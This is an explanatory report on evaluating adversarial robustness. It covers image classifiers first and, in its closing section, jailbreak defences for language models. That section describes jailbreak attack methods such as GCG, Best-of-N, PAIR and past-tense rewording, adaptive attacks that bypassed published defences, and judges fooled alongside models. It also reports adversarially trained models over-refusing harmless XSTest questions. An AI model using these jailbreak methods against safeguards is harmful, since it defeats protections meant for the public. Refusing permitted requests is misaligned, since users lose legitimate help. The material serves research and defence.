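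Evaluators nearly always test both networks on the same pictures, however, which makes the comparison more precise. Pictures that both networks withstand, or both fail on, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If b pictures survive on network A alone and c on network B alone, McNemar's test uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Take two networks that keep 5,050 and 5,010 of 10,000 pictures, close to the top two CIFAR-10 scores in the benchmark. The lead is 40 pictures, and its weight depends on how many disagreements lie behind it:

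| Pictures on which the networks disagree | Survive only on A | Survive only on B | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 170 | 130 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 480 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,020 | 980 | 0.9 |

The same lead of 0.4 points is fairly good evidence in the top row and weak evidence in the other two. The accuracies alone don't show which row applies, so this test needs the result for each picture.

A test on 1,000 images can reliably detect only large differences. In the results from Stutz and colleagues, MART leads plain PGD training by 1.8 points, or 18 images. If one network was right and the other wrong on 100 images, z would be 1.8, which is inconclusive. TRADES's lead of 61 images would be convincing even with several hundred such disagreements.

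McNemar's test compares two trained networks. A claim about training methods also has to account for the random seed, because running the same method with a different seed produces a different network. For the leading methods on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.15 points. Two single runs of one such method would typically differ by about 0.2 points, and roughly one pair in 17 would differ by at least 0.4.

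Averaging three runs helps. The lead of PGD training with weight averaging over NuAT is 0.39 points, and the standard error of that difference between seeds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 0.18^2}{3}} \approx 0.14$$

The lead is 2.9 times its standard error. With only three runs of each method, the threshold is 2.8, so the lead is barely significant at the usual 5% level. The 1.05-point lead over FGSM-UAP is nearly nine times its standard error. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET's lead over PGD training with weight averaging is 0.11 points, about equal to its standard error, so those runs don't show that LIET is better.

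Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. If results follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.94. For example, if the reconstruction above is right, one of ELLE's three runs collapsed, and an experimenter who ran it only twice could easily have seen two good results and reported 47%.

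Using more seeds doesn't remove the error caused by the choice of test images. All three runs of every method were tested on the same images, so if those images happen to favor one method, they favor it in every run.

Finally, choosing the method with the highest score in a benchmark favors methods that scored well by chance. Suppose twenty methods have a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, and each is tested on its own 10,000 pictures. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best method would score about 50.9%, a lead of 0.93 points over the group's average. The worst would score about 49.1%. Testing every method on the same pictures shrinks the spread, because an easy set of pictures helps them all. If each pair of networks disagreed on 1,000 pictures, the winner would still lead the average by about 0.4 points,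 despite having no real advantage.

If all twenty methods were equal, testing their 190 pairs at the 5% level would still show a difference in about nine or ten. A simple correction for comparing one method with twenty others lowers the threshold for each comparison from 5% to 0.25%. The lead of PGD training with weight averaging over FGSM-UAP passes this stricter test, but its leads over NuAT and LIET do not. It still comes first on both CIFAR datasets and a close second on Tiny-ImageNet, which is better evidence of quality than any single gap of 0.4 points. The order of the next three methods on CIFAR-10 means very little, because they lie within 0.21 points of one another.

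### Architecture and data on leaderboards

Public leaderboards compare models that differ in ways the FastAT Benchmark excludes, such as architecture. With the same PGD training and settings, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports AutoAttack accuracy of 48.51% for a ResNet-18, 52.19% for a WideResNet-34-10 and 53.26% for a WideResNet-34-20. A DenseNet-121 reached 51.58% with fewer parameters than the ResNet-18, so size is not the only factor. Changing the network can therefore raise AutoAttack accuracy more than switching from PGD training to TRADES.

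Training data can affect robustness more than network size does. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained with additional synthetic images was more robust than a WideResNet-34-20 trained without them, although the larger network had 16 times as many parameters. The synthetic images came from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The same approach reached 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 59.53% for an earlier method that used extra real photographs. This result counted as a record among methods without extra real data, so two entries in that category could have trained on very different numbers of images.

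*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that, by late 2025, all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench used generated data. A model trained with a new loss and hundreds of millions of synthetic images may rank above one trained with an older loss solely because of the extra data.

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, make a stronger objection. They argue that such data inflates the scores themselves. A generator that produces enough pictures will, by chance, produce some that closely resemble the test pictures, so the model in effect trains on near-duplicates of its own exam. They report three findings:

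- The synthetic sets resemble the test set much more closely than the original training set does.
- The test pictures that benefit most from synthetic data are those with the closest synthetic counterparts.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic pictures, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

The third finding is the most striking, but it has more than one explanation. Most of the synthetic pictures may be redundant, in which case a random 1% would do nearly as well. Selecting pictures by their similarity to the test set also uses information about the test set that training on the full collection doesn't. The ablation shows that near-duplicates are enough to raise the score, but it doesn't by itself show that they raised the scores on the leaderboard.

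The number of pictures also complicates the first finding. A collection of 100 million pictures will almost always contain a closer match to a given photograph than a collection of 50,000 from the same source, and adding more real photographs would have the same effect. If the synthetic pictures cover the whole range of photographs this densely, they will also resemble pictures the model is given after the test, and its robustness to those is real. The score is inflated only if the synthetic pictures resemble the benchmark's test pictures in particular, for example because the generator was trained on them.

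One way to look for such leakage is to check which real pictures the synthetic ones most resemble. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds the nearest neighbour of each synthetic CIFAR-10 picture in the feature space of an image network and records whether that neighbour belongs to the training set, the test set or the generated set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, so if a generator favours neither set, the nearest real neighbour should be a test picture about one time in six. If the generator has learned from the training pictures alone, the share should be lower. A share clearly above one in six would point to leakage. A more direct check would be to collect new test photographs in the same way as the old ones and see whether models trained on synthetic data lose more robust accuracy on them than other models do.

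Later results do not resolve the objection. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that diffusion-generated data, combined with training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations, consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But both sides of the argument would expect improvement on the standard test sets. The inflation argument is harder to make for ImageNet, because its photographs are larger and more varied, so chance near-duplicates should be rarer. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report that earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. That would fit the view of Pan and colleagues, but another possible explanation is that the generators were not yet good enough at producing such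 pictures.

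## How should a set of variants be evaluated so that others can reproduce the result?

Researchers can compare published methods only if they can still run them. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code from 211 selected defence papers and gave up on most after a few hours' work. They got the code from 46 papers (22%) working. This yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version.

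Most of the failures came from outdated libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11, or from missing instructions for installing the software or training a new model. The team stress that these failures don't make the papers wrong, since in many cases the team couldn't build a working software environment. An evaluator with more time could probably get more of the code to run. The share that failed may also differ for variants of adversarial training, most of which the team had already left out.

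An evaluator who can't run a defence can reimplement it, but this is slow and the copy may not match the original. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide to evaluating robustness that the team that attacked the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them. AutoAdvExBench warns that some of its implementations may be simplified or use poor settings, so a successful attack on one doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

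### One attack, several implementations

Attack code has the same problem, because two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. It tested them with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection of them on four ImageNet models.

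To make the comparison fair, the benchmark wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, whereas many libraries return only the last one. For attacks that work within a fixed ε, such as Auto-PGD, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

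The combined results of all the attacks give the best known curve of robust accuracy against ε, an early form of the attack frontier. An attack's score on one model is

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and each A is the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 10, so that an attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 8. If the best curve has an area of 3 and the attack's curve has an area of 4, the score is (8 − 4)/(8 − 3), or 80%. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over the models.

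The scores for Auto-PGD depend heavily on whose code the evaluator runs. ART and AdvLib are two of the six libraries:

| Dataset and norm | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

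The original code was among the best on CIFAR-10 but far behind on ImageNet, so always using it is not a safe rule. Cinà and colleagues looked for the causes in the code. ART starts the attack from five random points by default and the other two from one, so ART uses up its passes before the search reaches small values of ε. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't report changing one setting at a time to test them.

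The gap for ART also depends on the limit of 2,000 passes. With unlimited passes and a single ε, extra starting points could only help. But ART's ℓ∞ version failed on 5.5% of images even when the size of the change was unlimited, where a working attack should always succeed, while the original code succeeded on all of them.

Crashes are easier to notice than unsuitable defaults, which produce a believable robustness score that is too high. One library's version of the DeepFool attack crashes on certain labels, and another library's version of the FMN attack crashes while projecting the image back into the permitted region.

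*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. A simple audit is to attack a public model with a well-established result. For example, AutoAttack's result for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network is 44.04%, and changing the random seed should barely affect it. If a new installation gives 46%, the evaluator should find out why before testing anything else.

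### Shortened evaluations

Evaluators also weaken attacks on purpose, usually to save time. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, had one GPU and shortened the standard evaluation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by testing on a fixed random quarter of the test images, cutting the attack from 100 steps to 40, and leaving out FAB. The results were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that survive a shorter attack, and argues that comparisons between models remain valid because all of them were tested the same way.

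The shorter attack may not be the only cause of the higher scores. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the score on a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.8 points relative to the score on the full set. Wang used the same images for every model, so a slightly easy selection would have raised all the scores together. Anyone with the list of images could separate the two causes by running the full AutoAttack on those images.

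Testing every variant with the same attack can still produce larger errors for some than for others. Wang's method replaces the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class centre. It calculates the centres partly from the other images in the batch, using the old layer's predictions. A tiny change to an image can switch one of those predictions and move a centre abruptly, which makes the gradients unreliable. The original network doesn't use this rule, so 40 attack steps could be enough to test it but too few to test the modified network.

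Wang wrote an attack to address the gradient problem. It makes adversarial examples for the old layer and for a smoothed version of the new rule, then tests them on the real model. The Square attack provides a further check. This testing was necessary because an early version that used only the batch's own centres had looked robust but failed against examples made for the old layer.

The reported gains on the two CIFAR datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the larger gains are better supported. On 2,500 pictures, a gain of 0.4 points is 10 pictures, which would be significant in a paired test only if the two models' results differed on no more than about 25 pictures.

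A shortened evaluation can still be useful if the evaluator describes the changes and retests the baselines in the same way, as Wang did. Comparing its results directly with the leaderboard's would unfairly favor the new method by half a point, which is more than some of the gaps between leading fast methods in the FastAT Benchmark.

### DEEPSEC

In a benchmark of many defences, one mistake can affect every result. DEEPSEC, a platform from Ling and colleagues (2019), tested 13 defences with 16 attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) found errors in the attacks, in the training of one defence and in the analysis.

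DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and reused them on the defended ones. It described this as a white-box test, but it measured only transfer, which can greatly overstate robustness. The attacks also succeeded less often than other implementations of them, or than earlier papers had reported:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% with Carlini's code on the same model |
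| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% with the CleverHans library |
| BIM, which is PGD without a random start | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

The platform's version of Mądry's training method differed from the original in at least three ways. It mixed clean images into the training, used a small network and stopped after 20 epochs, although the method needs 83 to converge. The platform then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above it, contrary to earlier results. Someone comparing variants could easily make this mistake, because the faulty copy still trains and produces a score.

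The analysis also averaged results over attacks instead of using the strongest attack against each defence. DEEPSEC averaged over threat models too, so its overall figures mixed ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks. (The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change.)

Another comparison in DEEPSEC, between a single-step attack called LLC and its multi-step version, ILLC, used the wrong denominator. DEEPSEC tested each attack only on pictures that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. Against PGD training, LLC succeeded on 39% of its pictures and ILLC on 16.3%. ILLC therefore looked weaker, although it fooled the defended network on 163 pictures and LLC on only about 52.

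DEEPSEC also did not report any variation between runs. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Two runs of that code would differ by almost 8 points on average, more than many of the differences DEEPSEC reported.

Carlini examined only four of the attacks and one defence, but all five had at least one serious flaw. Some problems were visible in the published tables. In one case, an attacker allowed to change each value by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one allowed up to 0.2. This can't happen with a working attack, because every change allowed under the 0.2 limit is also allowed under the 0.6 limit.

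### A procedure for twenty variants

Suppose an evaluator has trained networks from twenty papers that all describe their method as adversarial training, and wants results that others can check. Designing a separate attack for each network would be the most thorough approach, but it could take months. The following procedure reserves that work for the networks most likely to need it and checks a random sample of the rest.

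1. **Sort by what changes at test time.** Load each set of weights into the standard architecture and check that it reproduces the published accuracy on clean pictures. A network that needs extra code to do so goes straight to step 4. Wang's method would go there even though its training is adversarial.
2. **Run one fixed attack on all of them.** Use the same version of AutoAttack, the same ε and the full test set for every network, after checking the installation on a public model.
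3. **Apply the diagnostic tests.** Compare cross-entropy with DLR, check whether Square beats the gradient-based attacks, attack the strongest wrong class's logit alone, and raise ε until accuracy should fall to chance. Test every trained network, because TRADES can mask its gradients with one seed and not with another.
4. **Escalate the suspicious ones.** Give each network that has an added component or fails a test an adaptive attack, which starts from the reason the ordinary attack had trouble.
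5. **Sample the rest.** Draw some of the remaining variants at random and give them adaptive attacks too, although nothing looks wrong with them.
6. **Publish everything needed to repeat the work,** including the methods that wouldn't run.

The evaluator also attacks a sample of the networks that seemed unsuspicious, because the diagnostic tests can miss problems. Attacking only the suspicious networks would not show how many of the others are vulnerable. The sample has to be random, and its seed should be chosen in advance. An evaluator who instead picks the variants with the clearest code may end up with those whose designers tested them most carefully.

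The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as a vulnerable variant. One reasonable rule is to count a variant as vulnerable if the adaptive attack brings its robust accuracy more than 1 point below AutoAttack's result. Later attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's result on ordinary CIFAR-10 models by half a point or less, so a drop of more than 1 point would show that AutoAttack had missed something unusual. Without such a rule, an evaluator could see a 2-point drop and then dismiss it as normal.

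If an attack breaks a sampled variant, the diagnostic tests have missed its vulnerability. The evaluator should then find the cause, check the other variants for it, and attack all those that might share it.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose all twenty networks turn out to be ordinary variants and pass the tests. The evaluator draws five and none falls to an adaptive attack. If eight of the twenty were vulnerable, the chance of drawing five from the twelve sound ones would be

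$$\frac{12}{20}\cdot\frac{11}{19}\cdot\frac{10}{18}\cdot\frac{9}{17}\cdot\frac{8}{16} \approx 5.1\%$$

This is just above 5%, so the result can't exclude eight vulnerable variants at 95% confidence. With nine, the chance would be 3.0%, so the result does exclude nine or more. In general, if K of N variants are vulnerable and the evaluator draws n, the chance of drawing none of them is

$$P = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

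For N = 20, larger samples give these limits:

| Variants drawn, none falling | Most vulnerable variants that remain possible | Chance of this result with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 5.1% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 10.5% |
| 15 | 2 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0 | – |

After five successful checks, as many as eight of the fifteen untested variants, more than half, could still be vulnerable. After ten, this falls to three of the ten untested variants. These figures are upper limits based on the sample, not estimates of how many variants are vulnerable. An evaluator with good reason to trust the family may believe that the true number is close to zero, but that belief has to rest on other evidence.

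The calculation covers only the variants from which the sample was drawn. If the evaluator has already escalated two of the twenty, 18 remain, and if five drawn from those give clean results, up to seven of the 18 could still be vulnerable. The calculation excludes methods whose code didn't run and copies of a method retrained with another seed.

It also assumes that the adaptive attack would have exposed any vulnerable variant in the sample. An attack that finds nothing may have missed a vulnerability, as many published adaptive attacks have. If the attack detected each vulnerable variant only half the time, up to 17 variants could still be vulnerable after five clean results, rather than eight. After ten clean results, up to nine could be, rather than three.

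The evaluator can test this assumption by trying the attack on networks known to look more robust than they are. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any new attack, using either defences that researchers have already broken or models deliberately built to be weak. For adversarial training, the feature-scattering and bilateral-training networks would be good choices, because they have no added components and PGD still overestimated their robustness by more than 20 points. If an attack exposes both of these networks but finds nothing new on the sample, that result is much more informative than the same result from an untested attack.

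### What to publish

A table of robust accuracies isn't enough for someone else to repeat or correct the evaluation. The evaluator should also publish the following:

| Item | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Trained weights of the networks tested | Another team retrains the method and gets a network that behaves differently |
| Fixed software versions and a one-line script that classifies a picture | The code stops running when its libraries change |
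| Exact ε and norm | Two evaluations use slightly different budgets |
| Attack version and all settings | Two programs with the same name differ in loss or number of restarts |
| Seeds for training and attack | Readers mistake a lucky run for a better method |
| List of test pictures, with batch size and order if they affect predictions | An easy selection of pictures looks like a robust model |
| Result for each picture under each attack | Readers can't run paired tests or combine two evaluations |
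| The adversarial images | A bug lets the attack exceed its budget |
| Methods that wouldn't run, and how the sample was drawn | Readers take the tested variants to represent all of them |

The evaluation has to use the weights of the network that produced the published figure. According to the page for Croce and Hein's AutoAttack code, the robust accuracies it quotes from papers may come from part of the test set or from another model trained with the same defence. A gap between a paper's figure and AutoAttack's could then be due to a different network or different test images as well as a different attack.

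Rounding ε can also change a ranking. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.03137, but some papers use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. GAIRAT, the variant that reweights training pictures, is listed on RobustBench with a note that it used 0.031. Mądry's network loses 43.1 points of accuracy as the budget rises from 0 to 8/255, or about 5.4 points for each 1/255. If accuracy fell evenly, the smaller budget would add roughly half a point to a model's score. GAIRAT scores 59.64% and the next model, listed without that note, scores 59.53%, so the rounding could reverse their order.

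The attack's name doesn't identify its settings either. An early version of Croce and Hein's paper describes an AutoAttack that restarts each of its three gradient-based attacks five times, and an AutoAttack+ that needs more computation. The later standard AutoAttack replaces most of those restarts with runs aimed at nine wrong classes. A result labelled only "AutoAttack" could come from the early or the later standard attack, so the evaluator should give the exact version of the code and list any changed settings.

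Per-image results take up little space and are needed to combine evaluations. Suppose a network classifies 87% of clean images correctly, and one team's attack reduces this to 50% while another's reduces it to 51%. If both attacks break almost the same images, the combined robust accuracy is 50%, but if the images they break overlap as little as possible, it is only 14%. Computing the exact figure requires the list of images that survived each attack.

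Publishing the adversarial images lets others check every success without repeating the attack. AutoAdvExBench allows any attack method but requires the attacker to submit 1,000 altered images that stay within the stated budget. An altered copy of the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 31 megabytes at one byte per colour value, so storing one copy for each of twenty networks takes about 600 megabytes.

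However, saving the images in that format rounds their colour values, which can invalidate the attack. With ε = 0.031, an attack may change a colour value by up to 7.9 on the 0–255 scale. Rounding this change to 8 exceeds the budget, while rounding it down to 7 may undo the misclassification. The evaluator should either save the unrounded values or check every image again after rounding.

RobustBench keeps a public collection of robust models, which makes it easier for outsiders to attack them, but it may be a long time before anyone does. In early 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten proposing new ones. The published code therefore needs to run years later, on a computer the original evaluator has never used.

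## Does the same approach work for language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to make models resist jailbreaks, and, as with image classifiers, they have published many variants. The training carries over fairly directly, but testing the resulting models is much harder than testing image classifiers.

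### Training on attacked prompts

An image classifier should keep giving the right label when a picture changes slightly. A language model should avoid a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it. Each training example therefore pairs a harmful request with both a harmful answer and a refusal. *MixAT* (2025) gives the usual loss, averaged over examples, as

$$\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

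Here x̂ is the harmful request after an attack has altered it, ŷ is the harmful answer, and y_s is the refusal. Lowering the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and lowering the second makes the refusal more likely. The third term, which uses an ordinary request x and its proper answer y, is the only one that rewards the model for being useful.

The variants differ mainly in what the attack alters during training. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. R2D2 alters the text itself, using prompts from GCG, an automated attack guided by gradients. Searching through text is slow, and training a model with 7 billion parameters this way takes over 100 GPU-hours.

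Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on the embeddings instead. *MixAT* estimates that this costs about $20 for a model of that size, compared with $192 for R2D2. Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any real text, but *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), which introduced CAT, reports that CAT also made five models more robust to text attacks.

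Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations inside the network. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents ReFAT, a more targeted approach that removes an internal feature associated with refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. MixAT paraphrases the request and then alters the paraphrase's embeddings.

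All these methods produce ordinary weights and add nothing at test time. That would be a good reason to start with AutoAttack for an image network, but language models have no comparable standard attack.

### No budget and weaker gradients

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that robustness problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers.

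One difficulty in defining the problem is that there is no agreed limit on what the attacker can change. Image researchers limit changes to a budget, ε, because if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt, so language model researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. As a result, two papers can report success rates for attackers with very different freedom. It also isn't clear which successes should count. As Rando and colleagues point out, getting a model to repeat harmful text supplied by the user doesn't reveal a meaningful new weakness.

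Text also makes the attacker's search harder. A gradient shows how to change an embedding, but the changed embedding usually falls between tokens, and an attacker has to submit real ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on Llama3-8B without any added defence. GCG succeeded on 39% of harmful requests, while an attack based on repeated random sampling succeeded on 99%. An evaluator who used only GCG would have concluded that the model resisted most attacks. People also still find language model jailbreaks that automated attacks miss, whereas automated attacks outperform people on image classifiers.

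The large-budget test, which can expose a faulty attack on an image model, doesn't work for language models either. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that automated attacks on language models already have no budget limit and still often fail. A failed attack therefore doesn't show whether the model is robust or the search was poor.

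### Judge models

A program can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but evaluators usually rely on another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can fool the judge along with the model, so that the judge labels a harmful answer safe. A defence can also make the same mistakes as the judge. In the extreme case, a defence that blocks every answer the judge would flag gets a perfect score, no matter how many harmful answers they both miss.

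*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from five attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge's accuracy on answers to unmodified requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so this doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. The labelled set left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But evaluators count flagged answers as successes, so mistakes among them directly inflate the results.

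A judge's errors can also change which attack looks strongest. Suppose a judge reports that attack A succeeds on 90% of requests and attack B on 60%. If people confirm 40% of A's successes and 80% of B's, the corrected rates are 36% and 48%, so B is the stronger attack. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Best-of-N tries many variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to mark a failed attempt as a success.

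*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the ranking of the seven models it covers also depends on how the evaluator measures success. The study of judges did not include adversarially trained models, so nobody can yet say whether judges make more mistakes on some variants than on others.

### Refusing too much

Evaluators also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to this. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt. With either defence, the average refusal rate on ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions was below 1%. But the defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

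Adversarial training can have a much larger effect. In *MixAT*'s results for the model Zephyr-7B, R2D2 left the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, almost unchanged at 56.1%, but the share of XSTest questions the model answered fell from 98.8% to 33.6%. The loss function suggests a likely reason. If the ordinary requests in the third term rarely sound dangerous, little in training teaches the model to answer requests that do.

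### Five defences under the same attacks

Hu and colleagues compared several defences using the same base models, attacks and judge. They tested 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded, as AutoAttack does for images. The PAIR attack uses a second language model to write prompts, while the Inpainting attack uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. The "plain" attack sends the original request repeatedly.

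Two of the defences are new here. Circuit breakers, a related method, trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. Distributional adversarial training, or DAT, is the study's own method and applies CAT to prompts written by a diffusion language model. The MixAT version in the comparison also trains on some GCG prompts. These are the results for Llama3-8B, where lower is better in every column except the last:

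| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain | Inpainting | Any of the five | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
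| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Under GCG, circuit breakers ranked first among the defences and DAT fourth, whereas under the full set DAT ranked first and circuit breakers tied for last. The differences under GCG are also too small to support a ranking. Circuit breakers and DAT are five requests apart, and even if they disagreed on no other requests, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. DAT's 41-point lead over MixAT under the full set would be significant however their failures overlapped.

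Inpainting alone gives almost the same ranking as all five attacks together, so it would have been enough for this comparison. But an evaluator could not have known that in advance, and Inpainting favours DAT, which trains on prompts from the same kind of generator. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the generated prompts without altering the embeddings, Inpainting succeeded on 23% of requests and Best-of-N on 88%, so this training protected the model mainly against the generator that produced the prompts.

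The table also implies that the four attacks in the full set other than Inpainting together succeed on between 8% and 18% of requests for DAT, between 4% and 10% for MixAT, and between 56% and 81% for circuit breakers. Without Inpainting, DAT's large lead would disappear, but circuit breakers would still come last.

The four adversarially trained models have XSTest answer rates about 20 points lower than the undefended model's, although their MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points or not at all. The higher XSTest rate for circuit breakers isn't comparable, because that method's training data included XSTest.

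*MixAT* shows a similar reversal in tests with 40 requests and seven attacks. GCG succeeded on 0% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 12.5% against the model trained with MixAT. When success by any of the seven attacks counted, the rates were 77.5% for R2D2 and 15.0% for MixAT (the paper's text gives 12.5%). R2D2 trains on prompts generated by GCG, so GCG is as poor a test of it as FGSM is of a network trained with FGSM.

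Results from different papers are hard to combine. One of the two papers reports that undefended Llama3-8B answers 66.0% of XSTest questions and the other reports 98.0%, so they probably ran or scored the test differently. Results can also differ between models trained with the same method. In *MixAT*'s tests, attacks succeeded on 40.0% of requests against the publicly released LAT version of Llama3-8B and on 67.5% against a version retrained with the public code.

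### When a cheap test gives the right order

A larger study supports using a simple test to rank models. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 small open models, some of them adversarially trained, with six automated attacks. For each of 300 harmful requests, the attacks together tried 727 prompts. The researchers also sent every model the unmodified requests. Across model families, the rankings from the plain requests and the full set of attacks had a correlation of 0.94, although plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models. A plain request took about a second of computing time, compared with about 29 minutes for the full set of attacks.

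These models ranged from barely defended to heavily defended, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five defended models in the table above, testing with plain requests correctly identifies circuit breakers as weak against Best-of-N, but ranks DAT fourth. A test that takes little compute may therefore be good enough to screen a mixed collection of models or choose a checkpoint during training, but still fail to distinguish between the leading variants.

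The six attacks in that study were also automated and not designed for particular defences. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should work on smaller problems with measurable answers, alongside realistic tests. They propose choosing a behaviour that a simple program can detect, such as using a word from a fixed list, so no judge is needed. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. Evaluators of image classifiers almost never know this, and knowing it would let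 them measure how much an attack misses.

Rando and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They accept that demonstrating a jailbreak on a real system is useful when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, such as robustness to ℓp-bounded changes in images. That problem remains unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for the broader problem if researchers can't make progress on narrow versions.

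Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss the main objection, that simplified tests would miss realistic attacks. People found some of the most revealing jailbreaks, which automated attacks had missed, by simply rewording a request in the past tense or more politely. Deployed systems also surround the model with filters and monitoring, and an attacker may target those instead. Image research had the same problem, because models that resisted small ℓp changes could still fail when the colours or the weather changed.

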